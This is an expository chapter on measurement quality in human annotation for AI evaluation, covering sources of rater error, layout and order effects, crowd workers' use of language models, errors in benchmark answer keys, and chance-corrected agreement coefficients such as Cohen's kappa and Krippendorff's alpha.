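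When tone influences a measure of accuracy, psychometricians call the effect construct-irrelevant variance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for it by giving five language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers, told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors in the replies. The three researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the percentage of replies in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

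| Tone of the replies | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found more errors in the authoritative replies than in the cautious ones, while the crowd workers found fewer. Compared with the researchers, the crowd workers reported errors at more than half the rate in cautious replies but less than a tenth of the rate in authoritative ones.

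The experiment's percentages are consistent with only about 50 to 60 replies per tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The hidden instructions changed the models' claims as well as their tone, and cautious replies tended to be shorter. A cleaner test would put identical claims in two tones. Even so, the crowd's falling error count is hard to explain without some effect of tone.

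Raters also had little time to check facts. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair of replies, which worked out at a median of over £13 an hour. That implies less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two replies. In a related experiment in the paper, crowd workers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another coefficient that corrects for chance, which the researchers considered good. The same experiment included replies written for a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although being paired with the wrong question doesn't make a reply's facts less accurate. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of details.

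More recent evidence comes mostly from arenas, websites where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on systems that search the web and cite their sources. They estimated how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning, with 0 meaning no association. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 and the number of citations 0.209. For roughly 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so users seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of whether they supported the claim.

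Layout matters as well. *RSI Arena* (2026) used 795 votes to rate ten models and found that bulleted or numbered items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). Adjusting for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 365 rating points to 208. But the models' typical answer length still correlated with their ratings at 0.72, down from 0.78 before the adjustment. Either the adjustment missed part of the effect of style or the models that write longer answers are also better.

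These associations do not show that style caused the votes. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a person's and an AI system's judgements of individual sentences. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9 per cent chose the AI system and 23.4 per cent chose the person. The paper attributes this preference to style and structure, which is plausible, but the preference test did not vary style separately from content.

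Other studies suggest that raters are not always swayed by surface features. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where 102 researchers voted on answers to scientific questions and could open the cited sources. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in citation count grew by one standard deviation, and rose by 1.8 points for a similar increase in the variety of sources. *SciArena* also reports that its voters clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. These voters may have been more careful than Search Arena's because they were experts, but the two platforms also differed in their questions and systems.

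The same data complicate the evidence that raters prefer longer answers. *SciArena* reports a length coefficient of 0.141, less than half of Search Arena's. Hou and colleagues found no significant effect once they accounted for citations, the models involved and how much content was unique to each answer. Some of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore be a preference for their content. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), human raters often disliked wordy answers from a model whose training had rewarded length.

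A team can test its raters with items whose order of quality it already knows. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. When practising lawyers compared two documents, they favoured the one intended to be better with a win rate of 0.669. When lawyers from the same pool scored documents against detailed criteria, the equivalent figure was 0.542, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The detailed criteria therefore tracked the intended quality less well, although they look more rigorous. A team that copies this design should match the versions for length and layout, because raters could otherwise pass the test by judging appearance alone.

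### One right answer, or several

All of this assumes that each item has a correct label. That assumption is reasonable for factual errors, but researchers disagree about whether it holds for concepts such as "demeaning" or "helpful".

On one view, every item has one correct answer, which raters approximate. Borsboom's definition of validity fits this view, since it requires the attribute to exist independently of the measurement. The best argument for this view is that a measurement must be capable of being wrong. If each rater's answer is correct for that rater, nobody can say that a careful label is better than a careless one. Many disagreements also come from vague questions. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* uses the example of whether a photograph of a Lego figure holding a Lego guitar shows a guitar. Two people who disagree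 about this probably see the same picture and need a better definition of "guitar".

On this view, a team should choose the raters most likely to be right and give them time and sources. It needs several raters per item only to average out mistakes, and the raters' backgrounds matter only if they affect competence.

The opposing view is that, for some concepts, people's differing answers are what the instrument should measure. Whether a joke is funny depends on its audience, and a remark may be demeaning partly because of how its targets experience it. The best argument for this view is that combining the labels into one answer settles a question of values while appearing only to remove errors. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about values, which the mathematics hides from the people most affected.

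Wallach and colleagues mention that a definition of demeaning text might leave out calling disabled people "inspirational". Suppose a chatbot calls a wheelchair user inspirational for having a job, and 80 per cent of wheelchair users find this demeaning but only 20 per cent of other people do. If wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of the raters, about 21 per cent of labels will be "demeaning". The majority label from five raters will then be "not demeaning" about 93 per cent of the time, and the majority label from 500 raters almost always will be. Collecting more labels makes the result more stable but gives wheelchair users no more influence over it.

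Someone who holds this view should decide whose reactions matter, sample enough people from each relevant group, and report how answers differ between groups. Someone who thinks there is one right answer might also recruit wheelchair users, expecting them to understand such remarks best, but would combine their labels into one verdict.

Disagreement between raters can reflect either mistakes or different preferences. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, and the experts agreed with the original users 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties. If each comparison has a right answer, somebody was wrong in the other 32 per cent. Miroyan and colleagues instead treat votes as personal preferences, since only the person who wrote the question knows what they wanted. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues consider the best judge of a search result to be somebody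 who knows the topic and actually had the need behind the query, and they treat other raters as substitutes.

Even when an item has several acceptable answers, some labels can still be wrong. Harvey and colleagues list subjectivity as one of five sources of labelling problems, separate from plain error, and a rater who clicks at random has not expressed a value. Collecting repeated labels from the same people and modelling the variation statistically can help separate lasting differences between raters from noise. Teams also have practical reasons to settle on one answer. Three of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still had to supply a single label for each.

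Part of the dispute disappears once a team specifies its measurand. "The share of British wheelchair users who would find this reply demeaning" has a single value, which a survey can estimate from differing answers. Whether a reply gives the correct dose of a drug does not depend on whom the company asks. The outcome definition of harm combines both kinds of question, because the effect of waiting with chest pain is a medical fact, but what leaves a person worse off is partly a matter of values. The company could ask doctors about the effects and a sample of its users about how much those effects matter, and keep the two sets of labels separate.

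## Where errors enter an annotation pipeline

Once the chatbot company has chosen a definition of "harmful", it has to turn the definition into labels, and every step can add errors. Harvey and colleagues divide the work into four stages. The first is task design, in which a team selects and prepares the items and writes the guidelines. Second, the team recruits, trains and pays raters and collects their labels. The third stage is quality assessment, when the team decides whether the labels are good enough. Finally, it replaces or discards weak labels and settles on the final ones. Published papers leave out many of these decisions, and some do not describe the labelling at all.

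### Five sources of bad labels

Teams usually notice annotation problems when raters disagree with one another or with a reference label. Harvey and colleagues trace these problems to five sources, which need different remedies.

They use "error" narrowly, to mean a rater's failure to follow the instructions, such as skimming a long reply and missing a dangerous last sentence. Their interviewees more often attributed such errors to tiredness or shortcuts than to cheating. The remedy is feedback or retraining, and removing the rater if that fails.

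Ambiguity comes from the instructions. If the rule is to fail any reply "encouraging self-harm", raters have to guess whether a bleak poem counts, so the team has to rewrite the rule. An item can also be impossible to label, however clear the instructions are. If the company's software cut a reply off after its first sentence, raters can't know how it ended, and the team must restore the text or drop the item.

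Subjectivity means the label depends on the rater's own values, as when raters judge whether a joke about a religion is demeaning. Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions and better categories. These help if the team wants all raters to apply one standard, but not if it wants to know how opinions differ. Identity errors occur when the wrong person, or no person, supplied the label. A language model's choice between two replies is not evidence of what people prefer, even if the choice is sensible. The team should remove labels that came from outside the population it meant to sample.

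Unclear guidelines can make raters disagree, but managers often treat all disagreement as rater error. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that some respond to low agreement by rejecting large numbers of raters and refusing to pay them. Suppose the guidelines fail any reply that gives "medical advice" but don't say whether repeating the dose printed on a packet counts. If 40 per cent of the available raters think it does, a majority of five will fail such a reply about 32 per cent of the time, depending only on who happened to judge it. The company could reject the dissenters, but 40 per cent of their replacements would read the rule the same way. If it kept rejecting people until everyone left shared the majority's reading, agreement on these replies would be perfect, but only because the majority's guess had become the company's definition, turning random variation into a bias. The company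 could have prevented this by adding a sentence to the guidelines saying whether repeating a printed dose counts as medical advice.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports checking the items and instructions first. Its experiment randomly assigned 165 American crowd workers to labelling tasks from 14 published papers or to a revised version of one of those tasks. The crowd workers disagreed more on texts where language models or other human raters had also disagreed, so part of the disagreement came from the texts or the instructions. But the crowd workers' agreement with the other human raters was low even on the more reliable tasks, and ambiguous texts cannot explain that.

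To find the source of a disagreement, Harvey and colleagues suggest letting raters mark items as impossible to judge, which helps separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. They also suggest having raters relabel some items later, to separate ambiguity from subjectivity. This second check is less decisive than they imply, because a rater who always reads "medical advice" the same way will repeat the same label, just as a rater with firm values will. Relabeling can expose momentary mistakes, but a better test for ambiguity is to give half the raters a clearer instruction and see whether they agree more.

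### Task design: preparation, layout and wording

Errors can enter before any rater sees an item. Harvey and colleagues interviewed someone who had asked crowd workers how clear websites' terms of service were. Removing the web pages' formatting code would have lost the bold type and font sizes that affect clarity, but leaving it in would have made the text harder to read.

Screen layout also affects labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters to one of five layouts for labeling the same 3,000 tweets. All raters had the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and each tweet received three labels per layout. The table gives the percentage of labels that marked a tweet as hate speech or as offensive.

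| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because raters stop thinking about a tweet once they have ticked one box. It needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice.

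Some differences in the table are better supported than others. Kern and colleagues report that when the two questions followed each other, asking about hate speech second rather than first significantly reduced the share of hate-speech labels, from 29.6 to 28.2 per cent. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but it treats every label as independent, and labels from the same rater are not. The 6.7-point gap between the lowest and highest shares is much harder to attribute to chance.

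Layout also changed the scores of AI systems. Kern and colleagues trained language models on each of the five sets of labels and tested every model on all five. On the single-screen labels, models that detected offensive language scored below average, while models that detected hate speech scored highest. If a company and its competitor used test labels collected with different layouts, the difference between their systems' scores could therefore come from the layouts rather than the systems.

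A team cannot simply correct for the layout, because its effect varies between experiments. Kern and colleagues also report an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which raters marked 40.0 per cent of tweets as offensive on a single screen and 33.8 or 35.4 per cent on separate screens, depending on the order. Splitting the questions reduced the share of offensive labels in this earlier experiment but raised it in the later one.

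The wording of a task also affects the labels. Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them, and opinions are more sensitive to such changes than facts. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 raters completed a version of a harm-rating task that drew out their lived experience, and 44 completed a control version. For the same 30 items, the mean harm rating was 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the control group. The difference was 0.28 among raters with relevant experience and 0.40 among those without it. Recalling relevant experience therefore cannot fully explain the higher ratings, which are not necessarily more valid.

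### Collection: order and fatigue

Raters can judge an item by comparing it with the ones they have just labelled. While relabelling texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed that they tended to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. This is weak evidence because it is one person's impression, but other researchers have found order effects in ratings of emotion and product reviews. Beck and colleagues (2024) also found them in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

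Each Estonian rater saw the texts in a different random order. In a fixed order, each text would have biased every rater's next score in the same way, without reducing agreement. Random order turns this bias into random variation, which lowers agreement but shrinks as the team averages more labels. A team that judges its design by agreement alone might therefore choose a fixed order, even though it is worse.

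Fatigue is a plausible source of error but is hard to isolate. In two of the layouts tested by Kern and colleagues, raters answered one question about each tweet in a batch of up to 50, then went through the batch again to answer the other. Raters marked 59.0 per cent of tweets as containing offensive language when that question came first and 54.4 per cent when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5 and 31.8 per cent. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired raters may have done worse work in the second pass. But those raters had also seen every tweet before and had just judged it by another standard, and either could have changed their answers. Repeating some early items near the end of a session would test fatigue more directly, though raters may remember them.

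Some labelling jobs are long enough to tire people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced DICES, a collection of labelled conversations between people and a chatbot. For one part of it, every rater judged 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. At the median of two minutes per conversation, that is nearly 12 hours of work.

### Collection: pay and screening

Poor screening of annotators can raise the cost of usable labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several, and discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. All 41 were still paid, so the cost of 100 usable labelled examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100. Self-described expertise in English was evidently a poor screen. Crowd workers who claimed it were right 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for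 the students, although the samples were too small to rule out chance.

Pay can also distort the information raters give about themselves. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) prefer country of birth to nationality as an indicator of culture, because people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns the highest wages on a platform.

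Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters who judged the 350 DICES conversations, including some who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. A related analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often. The researchers inspected each flagged rater's answers before excluding a total of 31 people. This inspection matters because a rater from a small group may disagree with everyone else for good reasons.

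### Collection: who the raters are

After removing the 19 raters, Aroyo and colleagues still had 104 labels per conversation, while most projects collect three to five. In-house safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 per cent of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30 per cent, and the reverse happened on 4 per cent.

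With so many raters, chance differences in who took part can explain little of this gap, and adding more raters of the same kind would probably not close it. The scoring rule cannot explain it either. A rater who answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions was counted as finding the whole conversation unsafe, which should have made the crowd stricter. The crowd was not necessarily wrong, however, because the experts also wrote the company's rater guidelines. They may have been better at applying its policy without being better judges of what people find unsafe.

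Differences within the crowd are harder to predict. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* combined 101,286 judgements from 252 raters in the United States and India. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 per cent less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call one unsafe. The East Asian group had only 24 raters, including men, so the estimate for East Asian women depends on very few people.

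Saakyan and colleagues analysed eight datasets and found that age, gender and ethnicity accounted, on average, for about 5 per cent of the variation between raters. Cultural region, analysed separately, also accounted for about 5 per cent. Most of the variation was therefore between individuals, and balancing a rater pool by demographic group will not remove it.

Small average effects can still change the labels of particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their answers to a worldwide values survey, then counted the items that only one group would probably have called unsafe. These made up roughly 10 per cent of items in most of the datasets, including 130 of 990 conversations in another part of DICES. The group with more traditional values and more concern for security would have called 107 of those 130 unsafe. A team that left out this group would have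 rated the chatbot safer than that group would have rated it.

The 10 per cent is a rough figure. Items that divide raters evenly everywhere can end up on different sides of the threshold by chance, and a stricter threshold reduced the share to about 3 per cent. Not every task shows such differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, and the tendency to favour a given trait was similar across demographic groups. But most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, and two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about individual scenarios.

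### Rare categories

Random mistakes usually cancel out in an average, but not in a count of something rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a rater catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless replies. The rater then flags 585 replies, 495 of them harmless, and reports a harm rate of nearly 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

If five raters wrongly flag harmless replies independently of one another, taking their majority vote lowers the estimated share of harmful replies to about 1.1 per cent. But if all the raters misjudge the same harmless replies, for instance because a recipe mentions a knife, the estimate stays near 6 per cent however many raters vote. A check on 200 random replies would include only about two harmful ones, so the company should instead have experts judge separate samples of flagged and unflagged replies.

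### Raters who use language models

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated a summarising task on Mechanical Turk for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Using keystroke records and a synthetic-text detector, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the crowd workers had used a language model. Summarising is an obvious task to give a language model, and they warned that the figure might not apply to other work. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in surveys from after ChatGPT's release than in surveys from before 2022.

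Later estimates vary by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people and found AI-assisted answers in under 10 per cent of cases on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides the best evidence on AI use by Prolific workers, because it does not depend on guessing from the text who used AI. Researchers surveyed 2,500 workers and, for 408 people who used ChatGPT every week, matched donated ChatGPT histories to records of 712,930 submissions (about 1,750 per person) made between December 2022 and February 2026. They concluded that AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few workers, but were routinely approved by the people running the studies. ChatGPT histories would not show use of other chatbots. If a few workers cause most of the problem,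 limiting how many items each rater can judge would reduce the damage.

Researchers have no reliable way to recognise crowd answers written with a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of these 100, 44 had noticed language-model use, most often because the writing sounded like AI or arrived too fast. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed it. Nine of the 155 reported using generative AI to answer the survey.

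Xu and Malkin found that preventive measures, such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste, reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes. None of their participants had used an AI agent that operates the browser by itself. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found that such agents make up at most 1 per cent of respondents on most platforms, though that may change. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested how well detection checks could distinguish 3,242 human participants from nine agents that each completed a survey 40 times.

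A rater who only clicks "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no writing style to examine for signs of copying from a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical check for this case. Language models label the same items, and the check tests whether a rater's labels still correlate with other raters' labels after accounting for the models' labels. Two people who read the same reply should notice some of the same things that a model missed. If a rater's agreement with others disappears after this adjustment, the rater may have copied a model. The check is less useful when people and models nearly always give the same label, because little variation is left to compare.

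Copied labels are particularly harmful when a team uses them to evaluate language models. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters in which people who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's own, and language models then scored higher against those labels. A team that shows raters suggestions to save time can cause the same bias as raters who secretly consult a chatbot.

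### Quality assessment: choosing the test questions

Teams commonly check raters by inserting items with reference labels among the ordinary ones. Two of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that these items need to resemble the rest of the dataset. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four questions on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. Such questions can catch people who are not paying attention or have misunderstood the task, but they cannot show how raters handle difficult items.

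### Adjudication: the labels that remain wrong

When labels aren't good enough, a team can collect new ones, remove some raters or remove some items. Removing the items on which raters disagreed raises agreement, but it also makes the test easier and less like what the system will handle in use. The team then either keeps all the labels or combines them into one final label per item to form the answer key.

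Answer keys often contain mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had crowd workers check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. These are minimum figures because the algorithm could miss errors.

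Later audits found similar problems in tests for language models. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5 per cent of its questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or an unclear question. Of the virology questions they examined, 57 per cent contained an error.

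Label errors matter most when systems score highly. If 6 per cent of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a system that gets every item right scores 94 per cent. A system that scores 96 per cent must have matched at least a third of the wrong labels, perhaps because it saw them in training.

Human screening can miss errors in how answers are graded. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automated tests that decide whether a system's solution passes. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers had screened the problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The second problem is a labelling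 error, and the screening was meant to prevent it. A developer who reads a test may not think of every correct solution it would reject.

### Scatter, bias and the checks that reveal them

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates a label's error into parts due to the item, the rater's lasting tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. It illustrates each part with a true-or-false claim. The item example is a claim about coffee and depression that is ambiguous enough to mislead any rater. In the example of lasting tendencies, one of two raters gets a claim about vitamin D wrong both times because they lack medical knowledge. In the example of circumstances, the same rater gets a claim about Venus right once and wrong once.

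An error can act as scatter or bias, depending on what changes as the team collects more labels. A strict rater adds scatter if each item gets a random selection of raters from a large pool, but biases the whole score if the same rater judges every item.

| Source of error | Scatter or bias | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary slips and tiredness | Mostly scatter; bias if tired raters favour one answer | Repeat early items late in the session |
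| A shortcut that raters share | Bias | Insert items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Ambiguous instructions | Scatter if raters read them differently; bias if they share a wrong reading | Give half the raters a clearer version |
| Impossible items | Scatter; bias if everyone makes the same guess | Offer a "cannot judge" option |
| Differences in values | Scatter between raters; bias if the pool leaves out relevant people | Have raters label items again later, and compare groups |
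| Raters who use language models | Bias towards the models' answers | Record keystrokes, and compare labels with the models' own |
| Wording and screen layout | Bias | Randomly assign raters to different versions |
| Order of items | Bias if the order is fixed; scatter if it is random | Compare labels for the same item in different positions |
| False alarms in a rare category | Bias in the reported rate, even if the mistakes are random | Have experts judge samples of flagged and unflagged items |
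| Make-up of the rater pool | Bias | Compare groups, and repeat the collection with a different pool |
| Wrong labels in an answer key | Bias against systems that answer correctly | Recheck a random sample and the items that strong systems fail |

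## Agreement between raters and consistency of a single rater

The simplest check for scatter between raters is raw agreement, the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. If two raters never read the replies and each mark 93 per cent of them safe at random, they will agree on about 87 per cent.

### Correcting for chance

A chance-corrected coefficient compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement they would show if their labels had nothing to do with the items. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, give its general form:

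agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average score over all pairs of labels that two raters gave the same reply, where a pair scores 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The expected disagreement is the same average after shuffling, which pairs one rater's label for a reply with the other rater's label for a randomly chosen reply. The coefficient is 1 if the raters never disagree, about 0 if they ignore the replies, because shuffling then makes no difference, and negative if they disagree more than shuffled labels would.

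Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, applies this to two raters who both label every item. Textbooks usually write it in terms of observed agreement, Po, and the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

This is the same formula, because disagreement is 1 minus agreement. Cohen calculated Pe from how often each rater uses each label, so a strict rater and a lenient one keep their separate rates of saying "unsafe".

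Krippendorff's alpha pools all the raters' labels and draws pairs from the pool, which treats the raters as interchangeable. It also lets researchers choose how to score a disagreement. With squared differences on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing labels, but this is exact only in special cases, because kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies and alpha combines them.

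| Coefficient | Raters | Scale | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Categories; a weighted version handles ordered scales | Not allowed |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number, and they may change from item to item | Categories | Every item needs the same number of labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, and they may change from item to item | Categories, ordered scales or numbers | Allowed, if enough items have at least two labels |

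Crowd workers usually label only part of a dataset, and alpha can be calculated despite the missing labels. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's kappa is invalid for such rotating pools of raters because its chance term assumes two particular people. If raters skip the items they find hardest, however, alpha will make them look more consistent than they are.

### Rare categories

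Suppose two raters label 100 of the chatbot's replies. They agree that 45 are safe and 45 are unsafe. They disagree on the other ten, and each rater calls five of those unsafe. Raw agreement is 90 per cent. Each rater says "safe" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

Now suppose both raters call 88 replies safe and 2 unsafe, and disagree on the other ten as before. Raw agreement is still 90 per cent. But each rater says "safe" 93 times in 100, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87, and kappa falls to about 0.23.

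The raters could have been just as careful with the second set. We would expect both results if each rater independently mislabels about 5 per cent of replies, and half the replies are unsafe in the first set but only about 2 per cent in the second. The labels are less informative in the second set, where about five of the seven replies that each rater flags are false alarms.

Statisticians have called this drop the kappa paradox since around 1990, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out both positions. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the labels, as if raters had assigned every one of them at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things measured hardly differ. The kitchen scale had the same problem with biscuits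 from one tray. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* supports Kraemer's view by treating kappa as the categorical version of reliability as a share of variance.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to kappa. Bennett's S assumes that raters who guess use all categories equally often. With two categories, it equals the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is 2Po − 1. For two categories, the chance term in Gwet's AC1 is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of labels in one category, averaged across raters. In the second example, this term is 0.13, compared with 0.87 for kappa. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses macro-F1, which measures agreement separately for each category and averages the results, so the rare category counts as much as the common one.

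The table applies these measures to both examples and to a third, in which one rater calls seven replies unsafe and the other clicks "safe" 100 times without reading.

| Measure | Half unsafe | Few unsafe | One rater always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
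| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

AC1 and PABAK are highest for the pair that includes the rater who read nothing. They are reasonable measures of how often two raters will produce the same label, but poor measures of whether raters can find the unsafe replies, which is usually why a company collects safety labels. Kappa comes closer to measuring that, but a low value does not prove that the raters were careless. The counts are clearer than any coefficient. In the second example, the two raters flagged 12 replies between them, and both flagged only two of those.

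Recent papers tend to agree with Gwet. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked the output of an automated system for analysing social media posts, and kappa was 0.000 where one of them chose the dominant category every time. The paper attributes this to the paradox and cites AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. But a rater who always gives the same answer provides no evidence that they can spot the exceptions. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) has a better case for setting kappa aside. Its two raters gave identical scores for the form of legal summaries 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which raters agreed in 14 cases out of 14. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement, or zero divided by zero if every label is the same,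 so the reported 0.00 must be a convention.

Rare categories also make kappa more uncertain. By the standard large-sample formula, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92 in the first example and from about −0.09 to 0.56 in the second, where the estimate depends heavily on the two replies that both raters flagged. James recommends reporting such intervals, which would stop teams from reading much into a difference between 0.2 and 0.4.

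### Where the 0.6 threshold comes from

Wong and colleagues trace the common requirement of 0.6 to a 1977 table by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, which calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha. He advised researchers to prefer values of at least 0.80 and to draw no conclusions from data below 0.67.

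The 0.6 cut-off can mean little, because whether labels meet it can depend on which coefficient is used. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. Averaged over five models, kappa was 0.612, just above the cut-off, and alpha was 0.598, just below it.

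Wong and colleagues argue that the threshold comes from an earlier way of working, in which two graduate students followed detailed guidelines on material with balanced categories. Crowds are more varied, and many of their tasks are subjective or concern rare events. They give typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions and 0.3 to 0.5 for users' satisfaction or preferences. In research on emotions in faces, more than 80 per cent of the values were below 0.6. Harvey and colleagues question whether agreement is meaningful at all for preferences. Wong and colleagues propose comparing a coefficient with the results of repeating the data collection, rather than with a fixed threshold.

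Caban wants stricter standards, with an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released. The last two figures are Caban's own proposals. In Caban's survey of 55 papers evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected coefficient. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular failures, so the proportion may not hold for the field. Wong and colleagues point out that no coefficient was reported for ImageNet or the reading-comprehension test SQuAD either.

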